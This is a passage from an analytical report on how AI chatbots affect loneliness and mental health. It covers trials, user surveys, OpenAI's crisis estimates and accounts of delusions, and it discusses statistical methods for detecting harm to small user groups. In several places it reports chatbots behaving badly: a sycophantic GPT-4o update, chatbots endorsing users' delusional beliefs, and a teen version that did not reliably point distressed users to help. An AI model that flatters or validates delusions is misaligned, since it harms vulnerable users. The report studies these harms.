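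The test provides less evidence about harm than it seems to. Participants rated the chatbot's effect on their social interactions and on their relationships from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), with 4 as neutral. The researchers then measured how far each answer was from 4 in either direction. Someone who found Replika slightly harmful therefore scored the same as someone who found it slightly helpful. If Replika had harmed vulnerable users and helped the others by the same amount, the two groups would have had identical scores. With only 31 people in one group, the test could also have missed a fairly large difference by chance.

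Another result from the same trial suggests that people who want company may respond to chatbots more strongly. Participants who began the trial wanting someone to talk to were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, and those who saw it as humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives. The reported effects were mostly positive, and the more humanlike participants found Replika, the more helpful they said it was. But people who are fond of a chatbot may overstate its benefits, and scores on the separate social health questionnaire were not related to how humanlike participants found Replika. Loneliness itself did not predict how humanlike they found it.

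More worryingly, the March 2025 version of the paper by Fang and colleagues reports that, among people who already socialised little, personal conversations reduced socialising compared with conversations on topics of their own choice (p = 0.02). The same analysis also has more encouraging results. For instance, people who were already emotionally dependent on the chatbot became less so if they had the engaging voice instead of text. But the researchers took their "initial" measure of dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week, which weakens that comparison. With three types of chatbot, three types of topic and four outcomes, some significant results would probably turn up by chance.

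The paper also reports that people who tended to form strong attachments, or to avoid their own emotions, were lonelier at the end of the trial than their starting loneliness would predict. These people might be especially sensitive to chatbots, or they might equally have become lonelier that month without one. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

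None of this is good evidence that isolated users are safe. The two trials that looked at isolation or vulnerability produced one null result, from a measure that ignored the direction of the effect, and a few other results that point in both directions. Zhao and colleagues report moderator tests only for daily time and account age, which describe a person's history with AI rather than their friendships.

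### Surveys of people who already use chatbots

Surveys can include people whom trials seldom reach, such as those who have chosen an AI companion and kept it for years. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports on both the 28-day ChatGPT trial and a study of ordinary use. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the research as a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab. The team used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

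This shows that emotional use is concentrated, so an average over all users would mostly reflect people who ask for recipes and help with spreadsheets. But it doesn't show that harm is concentrated in the people who use it emotionally. If ChatGPT comforts those who confide in it, the benefits may be concentrated among them too.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Contrary to the usual worry about heavy use, people for whom chatbots were a bigger part of daily life reported higher well-being. Those who said they used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, and the gap was wider among those who used it intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. On these figures, the purpose of use matters more than the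 amount.

Isolation could explain much of the gap. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, and they tended to have lower well-being in any case. Zhang and colleagues tested whether companionship use made up for having a small social network or was especially bad for people who had one, and found no evidence of either.

The one-year follow-up, *Living with AI Companions*, could in principle show whether heavy use came before unhappiness. It controlled for well-being at the first survey, so its results wouldn't simply reflect that unhappy people use companions. It found no significant direct link between use at the first survey and well-being a year later, but it did find a small indirect one (about −0.03 SD for intensity of use). People who used the app more intensively at first tended to do so a year later, and people who were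 using it intensively by then had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person.

The second step of that chain compares answers given in the same survey. Someone who lost a job or a partner during the year might have become unhappy before turning to the app. The researchers measured time with other people only at the follow-up, so they couldn't tell whether chatbots had replaced time with friends or people had turned to chatbots because they were already seeing friends less.

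Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants (37%) came back. Most of the others had stopped using Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Heavier users and happier people were less likely to return. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each additional standard deviation of intensity and about 27% lower for each additional standard deviation of well-being. The follow-up was therefore especially likely to miss heavy users who were thriving, which could make heavy use look worse than it is. Heavy users whose lives got much worse during the year might also have ignored the invitation, which would hide harm. The researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, but they acknowledge that it cannot remove bias from causes they didn't measure.

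Surveys of current users also miss people who have stopped, even if everyone answers. They would leave out someone who tried an artificial companion, felt worse and deleted it, and someone whose confidence improved so much that they no longer needed it.

In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. Those who had longer sessions tended to be very slightly lonelier (a correlation of 0.10). The link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for personality, social contacts and problematic use, meaning use that a person struggles to control. This doesn't rule out that long sessions increase loneliness. They might do so by causing problematic use, in which case adjusting for it could remove part of the effect.

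They also sorted users into seven types, including these three:

| Type | Share of users | Use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fulfilled dependent" | 18% | Heavy, often problematic | Below average |
| "Lonely moderate" | 14% | Average, often problematic | High |
| "Lonely light" | 15% | About average or lighter | High |

Some people, like those in the first type, use chatbots heavily and show signs of dependence but still have satisfying friendships. A company that assumed everyone with long sessions was being harmed would misjudge them, and it would overlook lonely people who use the chatbot less. However, the boundaries between the types are blurred. A standard measure of how well such groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.04, so many people were about as close to another type as to their own. The survey was also taken at a single moment, so it can't establish whether "fulfilled"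 users are content because of the chatbot, in spite of it, or for unrelated reasons.

### How each criterion would use these results

A utilitarian would count the extra loneliness found by Zhao and colleagues as a harm of AI use and weigh it against what people gained. The trial can't show how much they gained. Giving up AI did not significantly change overall well-being or working hours, and the researchers did not try to put a value on everything the participants had been using ChatGPT for. A utilitarian choosing between a friend-like chatbot and a distant one would find no difference in health, a slightly better mood after conversations with the friend-like one, and more sadness when they ended. The choice would depend mostly on whether attachment does harm later, which a four-week trial is too short to show.

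Prioritarians can make some use of the surveys even though the surveys don't establish causes. If people who use chatbots for companionship are worse off, improving their lives counts for more, whatever made them unhappy. But this extra weight strengthens the case for chatbots if they comfort lonely people and the case against them if they deepen isolation. To find out which they do, a prioritarian needs to know how AI affects people who were already lonely, which is what the trials are worst at estimating. Someone applying the max-min criterion would need to know the effect on the very loneliest people, and a difference between averages shows almost nothing about them.

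A minimum level of well-being would be easier to apply, because researchers wouldn't have to work out how any individual would otherwise have fared. With random assignment, they could use data they already have to compare the share of people below that level in each group. A fall of 0.10 SD in average loneliness might come entirely from people with the lowest well-being, or it might leave their loneliness unchanged.

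Whether the friend-like versions breach a cap on the harm rate depends on what counts as harm. If wanting a chatbot more while liking it less is harmful in itself, these versions raised the share of people harmed by about 4 percentage points and would breach the 2.5% cap used earlier. If harm means a loss of emotional or social health, the trial does not show a breach, but it does not rule one out, because some people's gains could have cancelled out others' losses.

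A limit on individual losses is the hardest to check, because a participant who became much lonelier while using Replika might have become just as lonely that month playing word games. Partial aggregation has the same problem. It starts with the strongest complaint that any one person has against the chatbot, and these trials can't establish how strong that complaint is.

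## Adolescents and people in crisis

The trials that measured loneliness and attachment were too small and too short to show much about suicide or psychosis, the harms people usually have in mind when they object to judging a chatbot by its average effect. Most of the evidence on these harms comes from companies' counts of troubled users and from people who report that a chatbot harmed them or a relative.

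### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The company's chief executive had announced earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025), so we can convert these shares into numbers of people.

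| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the number who showed at least one of these signs is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and just under 3 million, if they hardly overlap.

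To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, asked outside mental health experts to review them, and used a detection system to flag conversations that seemed to fit. Such a system misses some real cases and flags some false ones, and because these signs are so rare, small errors can change the estimate a lot. The figure of 0.07% could come from a true rate of 0.05% if the system caught 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, or from a true rate of 0.14% if it caught half the real cases and flagged no false ones. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable.

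The count also depends on the period it covers. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the total for a year would still be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million. The true figure must lie between these two, but we can't work out where from a weekly share.

### Prevalence and the effect of the chatbot

These estimates measure prevalence, so they can't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed anyone. Suppose 12,000 of the 1.2 million people would attempt suicide in the next month if ChatGPT did not exist. With ChatGPT, the number might be 10,000 or 14,000, and OpenAI would report 0.15% in either case.

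Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them. In a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 20.4% of high school students had considered attempting suicide. OpenAI's figure is much lower, but it covers one week and only what people type, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT users are less troubled than these students. It would miss someone who is planning suicide but asks ChatGPT only for help with a spreadsheet. A fall in the figure could also be a bad sign, if users had stopped confiding because they had learned that certain words bring up a hotline number.

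OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT's replies are more relevant to whether it does harm. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in real conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in conversations about emotional reliance. Clinicians found that the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations, depending on the topic.

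OpenAI gave only relative reductions in failures for real conversations. A cut of 65% could mean that failures fell from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. The company's test results don't show the actual failure rate either, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and it stated that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. In those tests, the new model met OpenAI's standards in 91% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. ABC7 Bay Area nevertheless took this to mean that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time.

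Even an accurate failure rate would measure the quality of the replies, not what happened to the people who read them. Clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on what a good reply looks like. It is reasonable to expect better replies to lead to better outcomes, but OpenAI's figures don't test this.

### How much such a small group counts

The 2% of users harmed in the running example are a larger group than these. Suppose an update harmed only the 0.15% of users who show signs of suicidal planning and raised everyone else's score by one point. To bring the average change to zero, each person in the small group would have to lose about 666 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

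Giving extra weight to the worse off again does little to protect such a small group. If they fell from 40 to 20 while everyone else rose from 70 to 71, the update would pass even at e = 2. At that weight, it would fail only if they fell below about 6. A 1% cap on the harm rate would not protect them either, because with 800 million users it would allow harm to eight million people, more than six times the number in this group.

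By contrast, a minimum level of 30 or a ten-point limit on individual losses would rule out the update however few people it harmed. The max-min criterion would also rule it out if the small group ended up worse off than anyone had been before. People who worry mainly about rare, severe harm therefore have a reason to prefer such criteria to a mild prioritarian weighting or a cap on the number of people harmed. But a company can apply them only if it knows that the update caused the fall.

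### 185 accounts of harm

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed accounts that a support group, The Human Line Project, collected through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The form invited reports from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed their mental health, and from their families, partners and friends. After removing duplicates and answers with too little detail, the researchers had 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Two raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third settled disagreements.

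The median age was 35, and about two thirds of the accounts involved ChatGPT. The raters found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185. Of those 102 people, 47 believed that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102 cases, the account described the chatbot as endorsing the person's beliefs. Among all 185 accounts, the raters found:

| Feature | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Social isolation | 105 (57%) |
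| Relationship breakdown | 61 (33%) |
| Intensive use (most waking hours, or repeated sessions of at least eight hours or overnight) | 42 (23%) |
| Admission to hospital | 39 (21%) |
| Job loss | 31 (17%) |

Four relatives or friends described a death by suicide.

Some of these percentages reflect how the support group asked its questions. Its form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had become isolated, and listed delusions and psychosis among the harms to tick. Isolation appeared in 84% of second-hand accounts and 31% of first-hand ones. Second-hand cases may also have been more severe, and people who are losing touch with reality may not notice their own isolation. Delusions were also hard to judge from short written answers. The paired raters agreed in 71% of cases, and some of that agreement would have occurred by chance.

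The accounts suggest that a psychiatric history is an unreliable guide to who is at risk. Of the people who wrote about themselves, 55% reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The published figure for all accounts is 32%, but the form for relatives did not ask about earlier diagnoses. The raters also coded 83 of the 185 accounts as a suspected first episode of a new mental illness. If those judgments are right, a company that protected only people with a known diagnosis would miss many of the people at risk. But the raters often disagreed about first episodes, and relatives may not have known about earlier ones.

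Most people who gave a date said the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o that April, along with a feature that let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. The timing is weak evidence that either change caused the harm, because OpenAI began to withdraw the update within three days, and a form that opened in August would naturally attract reports about the preceding few months.

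### Why the reports give no rate

Morrin and colleagues call their findings a preliminary signal and say the data cannot show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. They also cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users from February 2026. Dividing the 126 accounts that involved ChatGPT by that number gives about one in seven million, but this is not a rate of harm. Most people harmed by a chatbot would never have heard of the form, so the true rate could be thousands of times higher. Some of the people in the accounts might also have become ill without a chatbot.

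Estimating the harm would require knowing how many users became ill and how many similar people become ill without using chatbots. Suppose one person in 5,000 develops psychosis for the first time each year, whether or not they use a chatbot. Among 900 million users, that would be 180,000 people. Many of them would have talked to ChatGPT beforehand, and some would have delusions about it because it was part of their lives. If ChatGPT raised the risk by a tenth, there would be 18,000 additional cases. A support group could easily collect 185 sincere and alarming accounts whether or not ChatGPT raised the risk.

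Health records could help distinguish the two. Researchers might ask new psychosis patients, and similar people without psychosis, how they had used chatbots before the patients became ill. If 40% of the patients and 30% of the others had been heavy users, the odds of heavy use would be about 1.6 times as high among the patients. Even then, the illness might explain the heavy use. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly and avoid friends, and so spend the night talking to a chatbot. Researchers would need to know which came first, so Morrin and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time.

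### Young people who ask chatbots for advice

Only 13 of the 185 accounts concerned someone under 18, and 12 of those came from the young people themselves. The low number doesn't show that adolescents are safer, because parents can report only what they know about, and surveys suggest that they often know little.

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 19.2%, or about 8 million people, had ever asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In an earlier survey with slightly different wording, the same team estimated 13.1%.

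The headline figure includes adults aged 18 to 21. Before weighting, 25% of them had asked for such advice, compared with 19% of those aged 15 to 17 and 10% of those aged 12 to 14. Of those who had asked, 43% did so at least monthly and about 6% daily or almost daily. Most (63%) had told nobody, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

The survey shows that many young people talk to chatbots privately about their troubles, and that a company that waited for complaints from parents would hear about few of these conversations. Of those invited, 58% took part. The survey did not cover which chatbots people used or how they fared afterwards.

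Younger children use chatbots too, although the most popular services officially require users to be at least 13. In a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or an AI companion, as had more than a third of nine-year-olds (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026).

### OpenAI's first report on teenagers

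In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. They average less than 15 minutes a day on it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), and fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours without a break.

An average of under 15 minutes a day is compatible with very heavy use by a few teenagers. If 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours a day and the rest for 11 minutes, the average would be 14.4 minutes, and the 2% would account for a quarter of all the time spent. The figure for long sessions is more informative, although its meaning depends on the period it covers. Three-hour sessions are far more common if 2% of teenagers have one on a typical day than if 2% have one in a typical month.

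OpenAI also reported that when ChatGPT reminded teenagers to take a break, they took one or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of conversations. The company presented this as a sign that its measures were working, but many of these chats would have ended within five minutes anyway. A fair test would show the reminder to a random half of the teenagers who had been talking long enough to receive one, and compare how soon each half stopped.

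On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published tests of ChatGPT for Teens, the version that OpenAI applies to users it identifies as under 18. Testers posing as teenagers in distress found that ChatGPT did not reliably suggest a crisis hotline or professional help, and that alerts to parents often came late or not at all. OpenAI objected that most of the testing might have finished before parental controls were active. This could explain the missing alerts, but it doesn't obviously explain why the chatbot didn't reliably suggest a hotline. Like OpenAI's own tests, staged conversations can reveal bad replies but not how often real teenagers receive them or what happens next.

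Neither set of findings shows how ChatGPT affects teenagers' well-being. A randomised trial could, but the trial that paid people to give up AI and the trials of friend-like chatbots recruited adults, and teenagers may respond differently. Google's trial of its tutor in Sierra Leone involved schoolchildren and shows that such trials are feasible in schools, but it measured mathematics scores, not mental health.

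### Differences between adolescents

Research on social media suggests that AI may also affect some teenagers differently from others. As mentioned earlier, a 2020 study by Beyens and colleagues found that social media use goes with better mood in some adolescents and worse mood in others. Li and colleagues, who draw on this work, describe a theory that media effects depend on a person's character, stage of development and social circumstances. If so, the average effect on teenagers could be close to zero even though some of them suffer.

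But individual results can differ by chance alone. Suppose researchers ask each adolescent 35 times how she feels and whether she has just used social media, then calculate a separate correlation for each one. Even if the true correlation were zero for everyone, with so few answers per person about 29% of the adolescents would show a correlation below −0.1 and another 29% would show one above +0.1. The researchers might wrongly conclude that social media harmed over a quarter of the adolescents and helped over a quarter.

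Asking more questions reduces the error, but slowly. With 140 answers from each person, about 12% would still appear harmed and 12% helped. It is better to estimate how much more people vary than they would by chance alone. Researchers can then say that effects differ without claiming to know which adolescents are worse off.

Even a precise correlation for one person may not reflect a causal effect. If a girl opens an app whenever she feels low, her data will link low mood with use whether or not the app makes her feel worse. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the adolescent findings do not establish a general causal effect. The findings are a good reason to look beyond the average when studying teenagers and chatbots, but they don't measure how many teenagers chatbots harm.

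### Benefits to people in distress

A chatbot might also comfort people in crisis or persuade them to seek help. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 92% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful, although most chose "somewhat helpful" and only 25% chose "very helpful".

These answers may overstate how helpful the chatbots were. McBain and colleagues point out that sycophantic advice can seem helpful whatever its quality. The lowest of the survey's three possible answers was "not helpful", so young people could not report that the advice had harmed them. The Human Line Project's form, by contrast, collected only accounts of harm. Comparing the 92% with the 185 accounts therefore doesn't show that benefits outnumber harms.

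The value of a chatbot's advice also depends on what people would have done without it. About four in ten American teenagers who have had a major depressive episode in the past year report receiving no mental health services. For some of them, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help. Other young people use both chatbots and mental health services. Those who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor had nearly twice the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice, after adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics. This could mean that chatbots supplement treatment, or that people with more serious problems look for help in more places.

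There is some evidence that chatbots comfort adults and companion users in the short term. Li and colleagues cite research that people felt less lonely immediately after using an AI companion, although the longer trials of loneliness found little lasting benefit. Even an hour of relief could matter a great deal to someone close to harming herself, but a chatbot that soothes her each night might also keep her from telling anyone who could help her more.

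Counting only harms would leave out the suicide attempts that AI prevents. In a hypothetical case where ChatGPT reduces the number of people who attempt suicide from 12,000 to 10,000, it might prevent 3,000 people from making an attempt and lead another 1,000 to make one. Some of the 1,000, or their families, might report what happened, but the 3,000 would probably never know they had been helped in this way, so no support group could collect their stories.

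A utilitarian would prefer this chatbot to none if the attempts were equally serious. A prioritarian would too, if the two groups were equally badly off. Someone who accepts partial aggregation would also prefer it, because the people it saves have claims as strong as those of the people it harms. A strict limit on individual losses would rule it out. People who think that causing an attempt is worse than failing to prevent one might also reject it, but only if they counted each attempt the chatbot caused as more than three times as bad as one it failed to prevent. The choice would be easier if the company could change the chatbot's replies to avoid some of the 1,000 attempts and still prevent the 3,000.

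## Can different effects be detected in a system already in use?

The largest academic chatbot trial described so far had about 2,000 participants. A company can give an update to 100,000 randomly chosen users, keep another 100,000 on the old version, and detect much smaller effects. But whether it can detect harm in a subgroup depends on how many of the subgroup's members are in the test and whether the company can identify them.

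### How many people a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Power depends on the size of the effect relative to the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study. An estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A study has an 80% chance of producing such an estimate if the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors from zero.

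With n people in each arm of a test (the group with the update and the group without it), the smallest effect that the test can detect with 80% power is

2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations.

| People in each arm | Members of a 2% subgroup in each arm | Smallest detectable average effect | Smallest detectable effect in the subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0.18 SD | 1.25 SD |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.040 SD | 0.28 SD |
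| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.013 SD | 0.089 SD |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.004 SD | 0.028 SD |

A trial of 1,000 people would include only 20 members of a subgroup that makes up 2% of users, so it could reliably detect an effect on them only if the effect was very large.

If well-being scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the small group's fall from 40 to 20 in the running example is one standard deviation, which is a very large effect. The company could detect it with 16 members of the group in each arm of a test, or about 800 people per arm in total. Detecting the average gain of 0.58 points would take roughly 20,000 per arm. A company that can measure the benefit therefore has more than enough data to find the harm, as long as it knows who belongs to the small group. If those users lost 2 points instead of 20, the company would need about 78,000 people per arm to detect the loss.

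Some groups are easier to identify than others. *Concise Summarization of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Using Total Variation Regularized Regression* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the kind of problem Microsoft wanted to find in its A/B tests, such as an update that works well on every browser except old versions of Internet Explorer. A company's logs normally show which browser someone uses, but not whether they are lonely, so the company might have to rely on a rough sign of loneliness, such as chatting late at night. If 10% of users showed that sign, including everyone in the small group, the average effect among them would be −3.2 points. If the sign were unrelated to vulnerability, the average effect among them would be +0.58 points, the same as among other users.

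### Why differences between groups are hard to detect

People often look for differences between groups by testing each group separately, which can be misleading. Suppose an update improves adults' scores by 0.05 SD (p = 0.03) and teenagers' scores by 0.04 SD (p = 0.18). Only the adults' result is statistically significant, but the two effects are almost the same, and the estimate for teenagers is less certain because fewer of them took part. The research methods blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons so many studies seem to find that an effect depends on some other factor.

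The right approach is to test the difference between the two effects, which statisticians call an interaction. This takes far more data. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) explains why with a study of N people who belong to two groups of equal size. Half of the people are treated, and the outcome has standard deviation σ.

To estimate the average effect, we compare the average of N/2 treated people with the average of N/2 untreated people. The standard error is

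√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

To estimate the interaction, we subtract the effect in one group from the effect in the other. This uses four averages of N/4 people each, so the standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large.

Gelman then assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. For example, a treatment might raise scores by 25 points in one group and 15 in the other, which gives an average effect of 20 and an interaction of 10. Because the interaction is half as large and has twice the standard error, it is a quarter as many standard errors from zero as the average effect is. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction with the same power takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

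A study with 80% power to detect the average effect has only about 10% power to detect such an interaction. When it finds a significant difference, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large, because only exaggerated estimates reach significance. Surprising subgroup results from small trials therefore deserve suspicion even when their p-values are low.

The number 16 depends on Gelman's assumption that the interaction is half the size of the average effect. If the effects in the two groups were 30 and 10, detecting the interaction would take four times the sample needed for the average effect, and if they were 40 and 0, it would take the same sample. His example also uses groups of equal size. For a 2% group, the standard error of the interaction is about seven times that of the average effect, so detecting an interaction half the size of the average effect would take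 about 200 times as many people. The difference in the running example is much easier to detect, because the two groups' effects differ by 21 points, 36 times the average effect. The need for very large samples applies to modest differences, and a company could still detect a catastrophe in a small group.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika found no significant difference between vulnerable users and others, but the groups had only 31 and 47 people. At that size, the trial had 80% power only for a difference of about 0.65 SD or more, so its null result is weak evidence that the groups do not differ.

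### Rare events

Crises such as suicidal planning are rare, so detecting a change in how often they happen takes very large tests. If an update raised the weekly share of ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of it from OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% to 0.18%, that would be another 240,000 people a week among 800 million users. Write p₀ for the rate without the update and p₁ for the rate with it. The number of people needed in each arm for 80% power is

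2.8² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²,

which comes to about 287,000. If the company's detection system caught only half of the real cases, the observed rate would rise from 0.075% to 0.09%, and each arm would need about 575,000 people. OpenAI has enough users for either test, but most companies and all academic researchers would struggle.

An effect on psychosis is even harder to detect. If a chatbot raised the yearly risk by a tenth from one in 5,000, as in the earlier example, a trial would need about 8.2 million people in each arm for a year, or 99 million for a month. The company would also have to find out who became ill, which it couldn't do from chat logs alone. For harms this rare, health records are likely to be more useful than A/B tests.

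### Searching through many groups

A company that doesn't know which group is at risk may test dozens of them, and by chance some will seem affected when they aren't. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (Xie, Chen and Shi, 2018) demonstrates this with a simulation of 30 subgroups in which the true effect was zero. The researchers tested each subgroup at the 5% level and found three significant effects. The chance of at least one false finding in such a search is 79%. They developed their method for controlling false findings at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, which has users in more than 200 countries. Testing each country separately at the same level would produce about ten false findings for an update that had no effect.

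The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 30 groups, a result would need a p-value below 0.0017. This makes false findings rare, but it also misses many real effects. Snap's method instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the findings reported. It uses a procedure that the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995:

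1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m groups and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate, q.
3. Give the k-th smallest p-value a limit of (k ÷ m) × q.
4. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit, and report that group and all groups with smaller p-values.

Suppose a company tests ten groups with q = 5%, and only these five have p-values below 0.05:

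| Rank | p-value | Limit | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |

The procedure reports three groups. Testing each group at 5% would have reported all five, and the Bonferroni correction only one.

In one real experiment at Snap, the method showed that a new layout had very different effects in English-speaking countries than elsewhere. The company then found that the layout favoured content in other languages and suppressed good content in English. In another experiment, Snap traced a fall in one of its measures to the users who viewed the most snaps, and engineers discovered that the app performed badly when it had to load a large stack of them. The company found a cause for each result, which makes the findings more convincing than a p-value alone would.

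In one experiment, Xie and colleagues set q at 20%, which allows up to one in five reported groups to be a false alarm on average. That seems sensible when looking for harm, because investigating a false alarm is better than leaving a harmed group unnoticed. But the method flags groups whose effect differs from the average, whether or not the update harms them. It could flag a group that gained slightly less than the others, and it would miss an update that harmed all groups equally.

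A company can also check whether effects vary before it looks for the people affected. *A Systematic Paradigm for Detecting, Surfacing, and Characterizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects (HTE)* (Cai and Wang, 2022) describes a test that Snap uses for this. If an update changed everyone's score by the same amount, scores would be equally spread out with and without it, so the test compares the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the two arms. Like LinkedIn's inequality index, it needs no list of groups. In the running example, if scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20, the update raises the variance by about 8%. A test with roughly 6,000 people per arm would probably detect this.

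A difference in variance does not show who was affected or whether anyone was harmed. Some measures produce differences for trivial reasons. Cai and Wang found differences especially often in counts of active days, perhaps because someone who already uses an app every day cannot use it on more days. The test can also miss real differences in effect. If an update moved some people from 40 to 70 and the same number from 70 to 40, the variance would not change.

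Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing their comparisons in advance. Phang and colleagues did this for the 28-day ChatGPT trial by registering questions about how voice and conversation topic would affect loneliness and dependence. A company could also register a few questions about lonely or young users. This method doesn't cover groups that nobody thought of beforehand.

### Causal forests

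A causal forest searches for groups automatically, with a safeguard against exaggerated findings. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, build one from many decision trees, as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of the participants and divide it into two halves.
2. Use one half to sort people into groups. Try dividing them by each measured characteristic, such as age above or below 25, and keep the division that best separates people with different estimated effects. Then divide each part again in the same way.
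3. Use the other half to estimate the effect in each final group, by subtracting the average outcome without the update from the average outcome with it.
4. Repeat this for many subsamples. A user's predicted effect is the average of the predictions from all the trees.

Honest splitting uses one half of the data to choose the groups and the other half to estimate the effects. If 15 lonely men happened to have a bad week after receiving the update, a tree might put lonely men in their own group for that reason. Estimating the effect from the same 15 men would then make the update look harmful to lonely men because of a coincidence. Lonely men in the other half give a fairer estimate because their data didn't influence the choice of groups.

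A forest predicts the average effect among people with the same measured characteristics, so it can't distinguish two users who share those characteristics but respond in opposite ways. Its predictions are also hard to check, because nobody observes a user's outcome both with and without the update. If a forest suggests that an update harms lonely men, the company should run a new test on lonely men before relying on the result.

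Forests find large groups more readily than rare ones, partly because of how they choose between possible divisions. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, give a standard formula for scoring a division into two groups:

(share in group 1) × (share in group 2) × (difference between their effects)².

In the running example, separating the small group from everyone else scores 0.02 × 0.98 × 21² = 8.6. A division into equal halves would need a difference of almost 6 points to match that, so a forest with data on the right characteristic would probably find these users. But if they lost 2 points instead of 20, separating them would score only 0.18. A division into halves that differed by 0.9 points would score 0.20, so the tree would make that division first, even if everyone in both halves was better off. The formula makes sense for someone who wants accurate predictions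 on average, because mistakes about 2% of users hardly affect the average error, but it is less suitable for someone worried mainly about those users.

In the widely used grf-labs software, each tree also uses only half of the participants by default, and honest splitting divides that half in two. In a trial of 1,000 people, a group making up 2% of participants would contribute about five people to choosing a tree's groups and five to estimating the effects. In forests that predict the time until an event, very rare events can prevent the trees from making any divisions, and the grf-labs documentation suggests loosening a setting if this happens. It could easily happen in a study of suicide attempts.

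Honest splitting can make real differences harder to find. Hou and Fernández-Loría compared forests with and without it on 7,500 benchmark datasets. Honest splitting worked reasonably well when differences between people were small or hard to detect. When the differences were larger, forests that used it needed up to 27% more data to be as accurate as forests that didn't.

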